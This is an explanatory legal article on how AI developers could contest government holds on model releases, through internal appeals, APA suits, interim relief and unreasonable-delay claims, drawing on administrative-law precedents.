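# Appeal rights and judicial review for developers subject to an AI release hold

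## Release holds and the ways to contest one

A release hold is a government order or pending government review that temporarily keeps a developer from releasing an artificial intelligence model or continuing to offer one. As of December 2026, no federal statute gives any US agency a general power to impose one, but two things come close. The first is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and section 3(c) rules out reading this as authority for mandatory licensing. The second is export control law, which the Commerce Department used from June 12 to June 30, 2026 against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This had the effect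 of a hold because Anthropic disabled access to both.

By mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework for the voluntary review (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A developer who wanted to contest a hold would therefore rely mostly on general administrative law, which Congress wrote long before such models existed.

### Why weeks matter

An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony over worries about American competitiveness and then cut the period to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. One commentary, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, approved of the cut because 90 days is "more than an entire product cycle." The events of June support this view. OpenAI previewed a new model,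 GPT-5.6, during the 18 days that export controls applied to its rival Anthropic's models. A developer that loses a few weeks may fall behind its competitors, and, as explained below, it cannot recover money for that loss under the main statute for suing agencies.

The government, by contrast, worries that some releases cannot be undone. When a developer releases an open model by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them, and no later order can retrieve the copies. A company can switch off a closed model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but users keep whatever they got from it beforehand, such as a list of unpatched software flaws. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the possible benefits of review before release include earlier detection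 of vulnerabilities and routes to abuse. Open models are the hardest to withdraw, yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the voluntary framework excludes them. A day later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding them.

A judge deciding whether to suspend a hold would have to weigh unequal risks. The developer loses sales and market position while a needless hold stays in place, but lifting a justified hold could do harm that no later ruling can repair.

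### Three situations and their routes

A developer's options depend on whether the government has issued or extended an order, let the review period run out without deciding, or only asked the developer to wait. Such a request is not strictly a hold, but it can keep a model off the market just as effectively.

If an agency orders or extends a hold, the developer may be able to bring an internal appeal, in which a higher official, a hearing officer or a board within the government reconsiders the decision. Executive Order 14409 does not create such an appeal, so it is available only if a statute or the agency's own rules provide for it.

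The developer can also sue, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them. The APA is now part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Section 702 allows anyone wronged or adversely affected by an agency's action to take the agency to court. It also waives the government's immunity from suit, but only for remedies other than money damages.

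Under section 704, courts normally review an agency's action only once it is final. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) gives the Supreme Court's two conditions for finality: the action must complete the agency's decision-making, and it must settle rights or obligations or have legal consequences. An order to keep a model off the market has legal consequences. It is easier to dispute whether the order completes the agency's decision-making, because the agency can describe a 30-day pause, and each extension of it, as a step towards a decision it has yet to make.

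The same section deals with exhaustion, the requirement to use internal appeals before going to court. As worded in the U.S. Code, it lets an agency require an internal appeal only if the agency has a rule that requires one and makes the action "inoperative" in the meantime, unless Congress has separately imposed the requirement by statute. To require an internal appeal of a hold under such a rule, the agency has to let the developer release the model during the appeal. An agency that fears the model will seldom want to do that.

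A lawsuit can easily outlast a hold of a few weeks, so the developer's most important request may be for interim relief, meaning a stay or preliminary injunction that suspends the hold during the case. Section 705 allows a court to postpone the effective date of an agency's action, or to preserve "status or rights", as far as necessary to prevent irreparable injury. How much that helps depends on how the hold is designed. If the developer was free to release until an order stopped it, suspending the order restores that freedom. If the law forbade release without prior approval, suspending a refusal would still leave the developer without an approval, and it would have to ask the court for a much bolder order.

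When it decides the case, the court must set aside an action under section 706(2) if it finds the action unconstitutional, beyond the agency's statutory powers, made without the required procedure, or "arbitrary" or "capricious". The court reviews technical safety findings under the "arbitrary" or "capricious" test. It asks whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a reasoned explanation, and does not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. It also considers only the reasons the agency relied on, so a developer needs to get those reasons in writing. Section 555(e) gives some help because it requires an agency that denies a written request in a proceeding to give prompt notice and, in most cases, a brief statement of its grounds.

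**An overdue decision.** If the review period ends without a decision, the developer has no ruling to challenge but can bring a delay suit asking the court to compel one. Section 555(b) requires an agency to conclude a matter presented to it "within a reasonable time", and under section 706(1) courts compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

Neither the provisions nor the courts have set a number of days. *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay*, a Congressional Research Service report, found that there is no strict rule on how long is too long. Judges decide case by case, weighing a list of considerations known as the TRAC factors. *Agency Delay*, another of the service's reports, points out that Congress can set a tighter limit than "reasonable time". A statutory deadline gives judges a firmer standard for measuring delay.

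The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are a poor substitute for such a date. They cap the period of access that a developer offers before sharing the model with others, but they do not require officials to reach a decision by the end of it. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no enforceable rights for anyone. On paper, a developer in the voluntary review can simply release the model if the government is late. A delay suit matters most under a scheme that bars release until the government responds.

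**A request to wait.** On June 26, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for the broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the request carried an implicit threat, because the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic two weeks earlier.

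The company may well have felt coerced, but a court would require evidence that officials had threatened to use some power against it unless it complied. The APA defines agency action to include rules, orders, licenses, sanctions and the like, and courts have declined to review such things as negotiating positions and press releases. A developer might add a free-speech claim if it could persuade the court that the First Amendment protects a model or its outputs. A company that has publicly described its own cooperation starts from a weak position on either claim.

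Developers may also prefer not to contest a hold. The law firm HSF Kramer concluded from the events of June that negotiation may bring faster and better results than litigation, since Anthropic worked with the government instead of suing and the controls were lifted in under three weeks. That inference rests on one developer's experience, and there is no developer's lawsuit to compare it with. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian teams lost access to the models, did sue over the directive, but as a customer.

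### Holds outside the APA

The discussion so far of suits over an order or a delay assumes that the APA applies. The President is not an "agency" under the act, so a developer has to sue the officials who carry out a presidential order rather than the President. Courts also refuse APA review in the rare case where a statute is so open-ended that they have no standard for judging the agency's action.

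Export controls are the one legal power the government has actually used to take a frontier model off the market, and they leave a much bigger gap in developers' protections. With two narrow exceptions, 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a) exempts the government's functions under the export control statute from sections 553 through 559 and 701 through 706 of the APA. That removes both the duty to decide within a reasonable time and the ordinary right to judicial review. A developer can still bring a constitutional claim or an ultra vires claim, which argues that an official acted wholly beyond the powers the statute gives. Courts can also issue mandamus, an order to perform a clear duty that leaves the official no discretion, but they reserve it for extraordinary circumstances.

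### What a court can order

When a developer proves that a hold was unlawful, the ordinary remedy is vacatur, which strips the order of legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains that an injunction, which orders officials to do something or to stop, requires a stronger showing, including harm that no other remedy would cure and a benefit to the public interest. In limited circumstances, lower courts send a decision back to the agency without vacating it. A developer that won its case this way would remain under the hold while the agency repaired its reasoning.

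Since 2018 the Justice Department has argued that the words "set aside" in section 706 do not authorize courts to nullify an agency's action for everyone. The Supreme Court has not settled the point. Most of the dispute concerns regulations that bind millions of people, and whether one judge may block a regulation for people who never sued. A hold on a single company's model directly binds few others, so the developer would seldom need relief for anyone but itself. But if the department's view prevailed, the developer might have to meet the harder test for an injunction.

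Even a developer that wins outright seldom gets permission to release its model, because the matter goes back to the agency. If the model was lawful to offer before the order, the developer can release it once the court vacates the order, until the agency issues a new one with better reasons. If the law required approval before release, vacating a refusal leaves the developer with a pending application. A suit over delay generally gets the developer a date by which the agency must decide, and the agency may still refuse.

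The agency can also end the case by lifting the hold, which normally makes the suit moot because no live dispute is left. In principle, a defendant cannot avoid judgment just by stopping the challenged conduct after being sued, but at least some appeals courts are more willing to dismiss when the defendant is the government. A short hold could end without any court ruling on whether it was legal.

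### Which court

Unless Congress provides otherwise, a challenge to an agency begins in a federal district court, where a single judge normally hears it. The loser can go to a court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. This default applies to developers today because no statute assigns challenges to AI holds to a different court. Mead (2024), in *Choice of Forum for Judicial Review of Agency Rules*, notes that the plaintiff may sue where it resides, so a company based in San Francisco could sue in northern California.

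Many statutes require a challenger to file a petition for review directly in a court of appeals. Some name one court. Others follow the Hobbs Act, which covers certain orders of several agencies and lets the challenger choose between its home circuit and the D.C. Circuit. Mead compared direct review with review that starts in district court for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. Direct review removes a stage and produces an authoritative answer sooner, while a district court is better at developing facts and narrowing the issues. Mead mildly favored direct review, but he was writing about general rules. The district court's strengths matter more when the challenge is to an emergency order against one company, based on a thin record.

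The D.C. Circuit comes up often in this field. To find out why, Fraser, Kessler and colleagues (2013), in *The Jurisdiction of the D.C. Circuit*, went through every provision of the U.S. Code that mentions the court. Congress has given it exclusive jurisdiction over some agency cases and made it an option in others, where many litigants choose it. It also gets few of the criminal and prisoner cases that fill other courts' dockets. Congress has tended to make its jurisdiction exclusive for rulemaking, independent agencies and matters of national effect. An AI hold could have national effect, which favors exclusive jurisdiction, but it would be an executive department's order against a single firm, which weighs against it.

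In the year to September 2025, agency appeals made up 24.6% of new filings in the D.C. Circuit, compared with 13.4% across all the regional courts of appeals, according to U.S. Courts. The gap was wider among pending cases, at 51.8% compared with 20.1%. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had an even higher share of new filings, at 33.2%. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* about similar figures for 2022 suggested that immigration cases may explain the Ninth Circuit's numbers. It also cautioned that the count of agency appeals probably leaves out APA suits that start in a district court. Under present law, a challenge to an AI hold would start there.

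## Precedents on when a hold can be challenged and suspended

A developer has to show that its dispute is ready for a judge before a court will ask whether the hold was justified. The leading cases on that point come from fields such as wetlands, fisheries and mortgage insurance. Two recent energy disputes are more similar to an AI release hold. In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended work on five offshore wind projects for 90 days, citing national security. From May 2025 the Energy Department used a series of 90-day emergency orders to keep J.H. Campbell, a Michigan coal plant, running past its retirement date. The coal orders forced a company to keep operating rather than to stop, but they were short and easy to repeat, like a hold that can be renewed.

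### Is the hold a final decision?

The two conditions for finality, a completed decision and legal consequences, come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a biological opinion by the Fish and Wildlife Service. The opinion found that a federal irrigation project threatened two species of fish, and it called for minimum water levels in the project's reservoirs. Another agency ran the project and was technically free to ignore the opinion. The Court still held the opinion final, because that agency was legally protected if it harmed the fish only as long as it followed the opinion's conditions. By the same reasoning, a developer could challenge a government laboratory's assessment of an AI model if another agency had to follow the assessment or take a legal risk. If officials only took the assessment into account, the developer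 would have to wait for their decision before suing.

A direct order is easier to challenge, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). Michael and Chantell Sackett had filled in part of a small lot in Idaho to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the lot contained protected wetlands and ordered them to restore it immediately. The government put the potential penalties at up to $75,000 a day. The EPA refused them a hearing but invited them to discuss the order informally. The Court held unanimously that they could sue, because the order was final even though the EPA might change its mind after an informal discussion. The government warned that agencies would use such orders less if recipients could sue. Justice Scalia answered for the Court that the Administrative Procedure Act presumes judicial review even when review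 makes regulation less efficient.

Justice Ginsburg joined on the understanding that the ruling decided only that the Sacketts could challenge the EPA's authority over their land. She left open whether they could also contest the order's terms at that stage. A developer may likewise find it easier to get early review of an agency's power over its model than of the conditions attached to a hold.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *United States Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co., Inc.* (2016). The Corps had formally determined that land where three companies wanted to mine peat contained protected waters. It could revise the determination if new information came in, but the Court said this was common in agency action and did not keep the determination from being final. The companies could sue without first mining without a permit and risking prosecution, or completing a permit process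 that, according to a study the Court cited, took the average applicant 788 days and cost $271,596. Most of this reasoning could apply to an AI release hold. A developer would not have to defy the hold to get into court, and an agency could not avoid review just by promising to reconsider when new test results arrived. The comparison with the permit process is weaker, because that process added nothing to the Corps' determination, whereas the rest of a safety review might well change the decision on a hold.

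The government would rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980). In 1973 the Federal Trade Commission issued a complaint stating that it had "reason to believe" eight oil companies were competing unfairly. Standard Oil of California sued to have the complaint withdrawn, alleging that the agency had given in to political pressure over gasoline shortages. The Court held that the complaint was not final because it only opened a proceeding in which the company could contest every charge, and its only effect on the business was the burden of responding.

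A developer must obey a first hold at once, as the Sacketts had to obey their order, but the hold comes near the start of an inquiry, as the FTC's complaint did. The developer's best argument is that the agency has finished deciding whether the company may release the model this month. That argument can fail. In *Nor-Am v. Hardin* (1970), the full Seventh Circuit declined to review the Agriculture Department's emergency suspension of mercury fungicides because the makers could still get an expedited hearing inside the department.

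The much more recent wind cases support the opposite conclusion. All five projects won injunctions against their suspensions, from four judges in three jurisdictions, according to *Five for Five*, a commentary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The judges are unlikely to have granted these if they thought a 90-day suspension was too provisional to review. A formal order that stops a release for 30 days would probably be reviewable too, though this is less certain if the agency offered a prompt hearing.

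A **formal extension** is easier to challenge because the agency has had time to examine the model and has decided again to keep it off the market. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the first Campbell order as a "Final Order", although it ran for only 90 days and the department could renew it.

Courts seldom treat an agency's letter asking for more data as final. In *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler v. CPSC*, a manufacturer sued the Consumer Product Safety Commission while the agency was still investigating its sprinkler heads. The trial court dismissed the suit because investigative steps were not final, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2003. Even a letter with a firm conclusion may not qualify as final. *D.C. Circuit Rules FTC Opinion Letter Not "Final Agency Action"* (Sheffner, 2018) describes a 2–1 ruling against a trade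 association that objected to an FTC staff letter about a telemarketing technology. In 2015, the Eleventh Circuit likewise rejected an argument by LabMD, a medical testing company, that an FTC complaint had "effectively determined" the legal consequences it would face.

A data request can prolong a hold as effectively as an order. If the law bars release until the agency approves a model, and the review clock stops while the agency waits for answers, each new request adds weeks without giving the developer a final decision to contest. The developer's main recourse is then to sue over the delay.

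### Must the developer appeal internally first?

The leading case on exhaustion is *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), which FindLaw reproduces. R. Gordon Darby, a South Carolina property developer, had used straw purchasers to get federal mortgage insurance. A hearing officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development barred him from federal programs for 18 months. The department's rules let him ask the Secretary to review the decision, but he went straight to court.

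The Supreme Court held that Darby could sue without first appealing within the department. Under section 704 of the APA, courts may require a plaintiff to exhaust agency appeals only if a statute requires it, or if an agency rule requires it and suspends the decision during the appeal. The department pointed out that Darby's exclusion would have been suspended during an appeal, but that was not enough because no rule required him to appeal.

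Under the ruling, Congress can write an AI statute that requires an internal appeal and keeps the hold in force during that appeal. An agency cannot do both by rule. The proposed FRONTIER Act, for instance, would bar early review.

A compulsory appeal with no time limit could easily outlast the hold. The Federal Power Act, which governs the coal orders, requires challengers to ask for a rehearing before they go to court. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) responds to a September 8 challenge to a Campbell order of August 20, 2025. The department issued its response on January 21, 2026, about two months after the 90-day Campbell order had expired. The act limits such delays by letting challengers treat a request as denied if the department has not acted on it within 30 days. For court review of a 30-day hold to be useful, the limit would have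 to be much shorter, perhaps a week.

A developer that immediately files an optional appeal with the agency may delay its own lawsuit. In *ICC v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers* (1987), the Supreme Court explained that nobody has to ask for reconsideration before suing, but that a party who does ask can make the decision non-final for itself until the agency answers.

A company can bring a constitutional objection to an agency's structure in district court without waiting for the agency's proceeding to end. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the maker of Taser weapons was facing an FTC proceeding over its purchase of a rival. By statute, companies challenge the FTC's orders in a court of appeals once the proceeding is over, but Axon sued earlier, in a district court. It argued that the agency could not lawfully act as both prosecutor and judge, and that the Constitution did not allow its hearing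 officers so much protection from removal. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead without deciding whether Axon was right. It reasoned that having to appear before an illegitimate decision-maker is itself an injury, which a later appeal cannot undo.

A developer could use *Axon* to get around a statute that delays review, but only to challenge the decision-maker's authority. It would still have to wait to contest the finding that its model was dangerous. Challenges based on removal protection also apply to fewer officials than they did in 2023. According to the Troutman Energy Report, the Supreme Court ended removal protection for the commissioners of independent agencies on June 29, 2026, except at the Federal Reserve. The President could already remove the head of an executive department such as Commerce at will. The most likely remaining challenge is to a hearing officer or an appeals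 board whose members have protected terms.

### Suspending the hold during the case

To win a preliminary injunction under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a developer must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case is decided, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Environmental groups in that case wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because the sonar could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. It added that, even if the harm was likely, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed it. A court could likewise refuse to suspend a hold that was causing a developer irreparable harm if it found that the government's need for the hold outweighed that harm.

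*Nken v. Holder* (2009) gives the test for a stay, which suspends an order instead of commanding officials to do something. A man from Cameroon wanted to remain in the United States while he contested his deportation. The Court considered his likelihood of success, irreparable harm to him, harm to the opposing party, and the public interest. It held that the first two factors count most and that the last two merge when the government is the opponent. It also refused to presume that deportation always causes irreparable harm, since someone who wins from abroad can return. A developer should therefore expect to prove its harm with evidence.

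Judges generally apply the same factors under section 705 of the APA. The section also allows a court to attach conditions, so in an AI case a judge might suspend a hold only for a limited group of customers, or only for a hosted model that the company can switch off again. The agency can also postpone its own order, and in cases that begin in a court of appeals, the challenger must ordinarily ask the agency to do so before asking the court. In *Request for Intervention, Rehearing, and Stay* (2026), the Michigan Attorney General asked the Energy Department to postpone the fifth Campbell order.

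#### When lost sales count

A developer can easily show lost sales, but they may not count as irreparable harm. In *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), the D.C. Circuit held that economic loss is normally not irreparable unless it threatens the existence of the business, because a plaintiff can usually recover money later. That is usually impossible in a suit against a federal agency, since the APA does not allow damages. The Supreme Court gave weight to landlords' risk of never recovering lost rent in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), when it allowed a ruling against the federal eviction moratorium to take effect. Some judges still require an unrecoverable loss to be large relative to the business. A start-up with a single model could meet that standard more easily than a company with billions of dollars in other revenue.

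In the wind cases, the developers showed that a short stop would have lasting effects. Sunrise Wind, a project off New York, was 45% complete and had cost $7 billion, and its owner reported losing $2.5 million a day, according to JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026). Judge Royce Lamberth based his finding of irreparable harm on more than these losses, noting that every court to consider the question had found such harm in "the loss of specialized vessels and resulting delays." Empire Wind's developer warned that the project would probably end if work did not resume by January 16, 2026. The court ruled the day before that deadline, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *Empire Wind Back on Track*.

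The government urged the courts not to second-guess classified assessments at such an early stage, but it did not persuade them, according to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in US Courts* (2026). Mondaq's *Court Lifts Stop Work Orders for Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* reports that the judge in the case of a third project, Revolution Wind, found that "purportedly new classified information" did not sufficiently explain why all work had to stop.

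An AI developer would have to make a similar case from different facts. It could argue that customers sign long contracts with whichever company launches first, or that the model will be out of date by the time the hold ends. Idle computing capacity would be a weaker argument than the vessels were, because the company can use the chips for other work. The wind projects were also half-built, and the government had already approved them. The wind cases are therefore a better precedent for a model that is already on sale than for one that nobody outside the company has used.

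Timing also limits the value of these precedents. Empire Wind got its injunction 24 days after the December 22 suspension. Sunrise Wind sued on January 6 and asked for an injunction on January 9, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Sunrise Wind LLC v. Burgum*. Its hearing was set for February 2, according to a filing by the New York Attorney General (2026). A 30-day hold imposed on December 22 would have expired before that hearing. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. Two courts have also ruled on Anthropic's requests for interim relief in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

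### Vacating the hold or sending it back

In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit set out the usual test for when a court may send a flawed decision back to the agency without vacating it. A uranium processor had challenged how the Commission divided its annual fees among the businesses it regulated. The court found the Commission's reasoning inadequate but left the fees in place. It weighed how serious the flaws were, and therefore how likely the agency was to have chosen wrongly, against the disruption caused by a change that might be temporary.

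Whether a court vacated an AI hold would depend heavily on why the agency lost. If the agency had plausible test results but explained them badly, a judge might well leave the hold in force while the agency tried again, especially for an open model. If the agency had no power to impose the hold, a better explanation would not fix the problem, and the case for vacating would be strong.

The Campbell litigation belongs in this second group. The government had asked the court to send the order back without vacating it if the evidence of an emergency fell short (Notice & Comment, *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*). The D.C. Circuit instead found that the department had exceeded the statute, which covers only a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate federal action. It vacated the order (Jones, 2026, *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits DOE Emergency Power*), and the panel was unanimous (Gearino,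 Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*).

### When the hold ends before the ruling

A case can become moot at any stage, even on appeal, and a court must decide whether it is moot before ruling on the merits. The D.C. Circuit (2026) sent a dispute over canceled climate grants back to the trial judge for that reason. Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reports that in August 2026 the same court threw out a judge's block on the administration's freeze of federal grants because the White House budget office had withdrawn the memorandum behind the freeze.

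Lawsuits over delay can become moot just as easily. Notice & Comment describes a case in which two people sued over slow visa decisions for relatives. The State Department then decided both applications, refusing one, and the appeals became moot.

A developer can also lose a favorable ruling if the case becomes moot on appeal. In a suit by noncitizen members of the armed forces, the D.C. Circuit (2025) dismissed the government's appeal because the Defense Department had rescinded its policy, and then vacated the ruling the service members had won. If an agency lifted a hold after losing in district court, the developer could release its model but might lose a ruling it would want to cite in a later dispute.

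The first of two main exceptions is voluntary cessation, which applies when a defendant stops the challenged conduct but could resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information." The Supreme Court held unanimously that this was not enough to end the case, and that the government must meet the same demanding standard as a private defendant. The ruling would help a developer if an agency lifted its hold during the lawsuit with a similarly qualified promise not to reimpose it, but would do little for a developer whose hold expired on schedule.

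That developer needs the exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review." It applies if the challenged action ends too soon for a court to review it fully and the same party can reasonably expect to face it again. A hold of 30 or 90 days is clearly short enough, since the Supreme Court treated two years as too short for full review in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016). The June 2026 export controls ended before Legion's suit against them could be fully heard.

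Repetition is harder to show. The evidence was strong for the Campbell plant, which had received its fifth emergency order by May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand* (2026). The first had expired the previous August. According to Notice & Comment, both sides asked the court to apply the exception. The court then decided the merits. The plant's owner was also still trying to recover its costs under the order, which an AI developer could not do.

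A developer whose hold the agency had renewed several times could make much the same argument. After a single hold, the outcome would depend on what the developer was challenging. A dispute over the agency's legal power or procedure would probably arise again with the developer's next model, but a dispute over one test result for a model the agency had since cleared would not, because the next case would depend on different evidence. *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), a case about political advertising, offers developers some help, because the Supreme Court did not require the facts of the two disputes to match in every detail.

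Even when the exception applies, the ruling may come too late to save a launch. The D.C. Circuit decided the Campbell case about 16 months after the first order and reviewed only that order. Petitions against later orders had been waiting for the outcome, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). A developer suing in a district court, by contrast, could ask the judge to add each renewal to the existing case instead of filing a new one every 90 days.

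## Precedents on unreasonable delay

A developer that hears nothing by the end of the review period has to bring a delay suit. It must identify a decision that the law requires the agency to make and persuade a judge that the agency has taken too long to make it. Most of the law on what counts as too long comes from D.C. Circuit cases on subjects such as telephone charges, generic drugs and a terrorist designation.

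### A decision the agency must make

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a plaintiff suing over agency delay must point to a discrete action that the agency is legally required to take. Environmental groups had complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might one day protect as wilderness. By statute, the bureau had to manage the land so as not to impair its suitability for that protection. The Court unanimously rejected the suit. Justice Scalia wrote that this duty was too general, and that enforcing duties like it would lead judges to supervise the agency's daily work.

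A developer's ability to challenge a delay would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the AI statute. A developer could enforce a requirement that an agency approve or refuse each model within 30 days, but not a general instruction to protect the public from dangerous models. A regulation with the force of law can also create an enforceable duty, but a statement of plans generally cannot. The groups in Utah had relied partly on the bureau's land use plans, which the Court treated as statements of priorities. A promise on an agency's web page to finish most reviews within a month would probably be unenforceable too.

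Developers in the present voluntary review would probably lose a claim of unreasonable delay, because Executive Order 14409 does not require any official to reach a decision. They could cite the APA's general duty to decide within a reasonable time, but the government would answer that a company lending its model for testing has not applied for anything. The U.S. Supreme Court has said in a footnote that a delay "cannot be unreasonable with respect to action that is not required." A developer challenging a delay under export controls would have an even weaker case, because Congress has exempted those controls from both of the APA's provisions on delay.

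### Silence, extensions and a policy of not deciding

The APA defines agency action to include orders, sanctions, denials and a "failure to act." A written extension of a hold is a sanction, because that term covers a prohibition or other restrictive action. The developer would challenge the extension under section 706(2) and argue that the agency's reasons were inadequate. If the agency is silent, that is a failure to act, and the developer would sue under section 706(1) and argue that the agency had unreasonably delayed its decision.

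The Tenth Circuit's *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999) involved both an extension and a missed deadline. In July 1994 the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the Rio Grande silvery minnow as endangered. It was also supposed to designate the fish's critical habitat, but it announced that the habitat was "not then determinable" and used a statutory power to extend its deadline to March 1, 1995. It made no decision by that date. Two environmental groups sued over the silence in 1997, and the Secretary of the Interior admitted that he had missed the deadline. Challenging the extension would have been much harder, because the groups would have had to show that the habitat was determinable in 1994. A developer that sues over an agency's silence can likewise avoid arguing about whether its model is safe.

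An agency can also announce in writing that it will not decide. In a December 2025 memorandum, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services told its staff to withhold final decisions on all asylum applications, and on most other applications from nationals of certain countries, until it had completed a security review. A second memorandum in January 2026 brought the number of countries to 39, and neither memorandum gave an end date.

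About 200 people affected by the policy and their relatives sued in Massachusetts. The government argued that the hold was not final because the agency would issue further guidance within 90 days of each memorandum. Both dates passed, and the government filed status reports but did not change the hold. On April 30, Judge Kobick (2026) ruled in *Doe v. Trump* that the hold was final agency action and probably unlawful. She granted a preliminary injunction to the plaintiffs who had documented their harm. In June, Chief Judge McConnell (2026) went further and vacated the policies in *Dorcas International Institute of Rhode Island v. USCIS*. He held that national security concerns did not shield the agency from review and found that it had used them as a pretext. He declined to add a permanent injunction.

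These rulings would help a developer if an agency paused AI reviews until further notice, because neither the plaintiffs nor the judges had to settle how long a wait was too long. The plaintiffs in these cases challenged the agency's power to stop deciding and its reasons for doing so. The Massachusetts plaintiffs still waited 108 days between their motion and the ruling. Both decisions come from single district judges and concern a policy covering whole nationalities. If an agency were merely slow to review one model, the developer would have no such memorandum to challenge.

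### How the TRAC factors began

Judge Edwards (1984), in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, set out the six factors that most courts now use to judge unreasonable delay. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had allowed AT&T to earn a return of up to 10% on its interstate and foreign services. AT&T's 1978 return was between 9.89% and 10.22%, depending on how it was calculated. In July 1979, consumer groups asked the FCC to decide whether AT&T had earned too much and, if so, to order relief for its customers. The FCC gathered comments by the end of the year, then took no action for almost five years.

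The second dispute concerned Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, which had spent about $500 million developing equipment for customers' premises. The FCC wanted to know whether telephone customers had paid for work that belonged to a competitive business. It asked AT&T for information in November 1982 and still had not decided the question nearly two years later. The FCC had also twice given the chairman of a congressional subcommittee a date for progress on the first dispute, and it missed both.

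The court drew these factors from its earlier cases:

1. A "rule of reason" must govern the time an agency takes.
2. A timetable from Congress, or another sign of the speed it expected, may give that rule its content.
3. Courts tolerate less delay when people's health or welfare is at risk than when only economic interests are.
4. Judges should weigh what a faster decision would do to the agency's more urgent or competing work.
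5. The court should consider what interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The court need not find any impropriety behind the delay in order to call it unreasonable.

Edwards conceded that the standard was "hardly ironclad" and sometimes vague. The court did not apply it. The FCC had promised to resolve the first dispute by November 30, 1984 and the second by June 28, 1985, so the judges saw no need to decide whether its delays were "egregious" enough for an order. They gave the FCC 30 days to state its expected decision dates, required a progress report every 60 days after that, and kept control of the case. They also doubted that the second dispute needed so long and told the FCC to justify the date. This helped people who had waited five years, but in an AI case, 30 days to name a date would be as long as the agency originally had to complete the review.

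The opinion also held that if a statute sends challenges to an agency's final decisions to a court of appeals, only that court can hear a suit over delay in making them. Otherwise an agency could avoid review by never deciding. The full D.C. Circuit approved this part of the ruling. An AI developer would sue over delay in a district court today, but would have to sue in a court of appeals if Congress sent challenges to AI holds there. A developer that sued in the wrong court might have its case transferred rather than dismissed, but even a transfer would use up part of a short review period.

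### A missed deadline and a queue

Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, had 23 applications waiting at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress had given the agency 180 days to approve or disapprove each one. By the FDA's figures, it had taken 262 days on average, and it expected some of Barr's applications to take between 389 and 669 days. It blamed the delays on a scandal that had forced out some of its staff and diverted others.

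The government argued in *In re Barr Laboratories, Inc* (Judge Williams, 1991) that the deadline was only advisory because Congress had attached no penalty to missing it. The court rejected that argument and held that the FDA had broken the law, but still refused to order a decision. It reasoned that, with the same staff and budget, putting Barr first would move every other applicant back one place and produce "no net gain." The fourth factor outweighed everything else, including the public's interest in cheaper medicine.

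This ruling is the biggest obstacle to a delay suit by an AI developer. If several companies have submitted models to one small group of government testers, the agency can say that speeding up one review would slow the others. The argument is weaker if only one model is waiting, or if testing is finished and the decision only needs a signature. Williams also left open the possibility of relief for an applicant that the agency has singled out for bad treatment. Barr alleged this only in its reply brief, and the court refused to consider it because it came too late. A developer with evidence that officials cleared its rivals first should include it in its opening papers.

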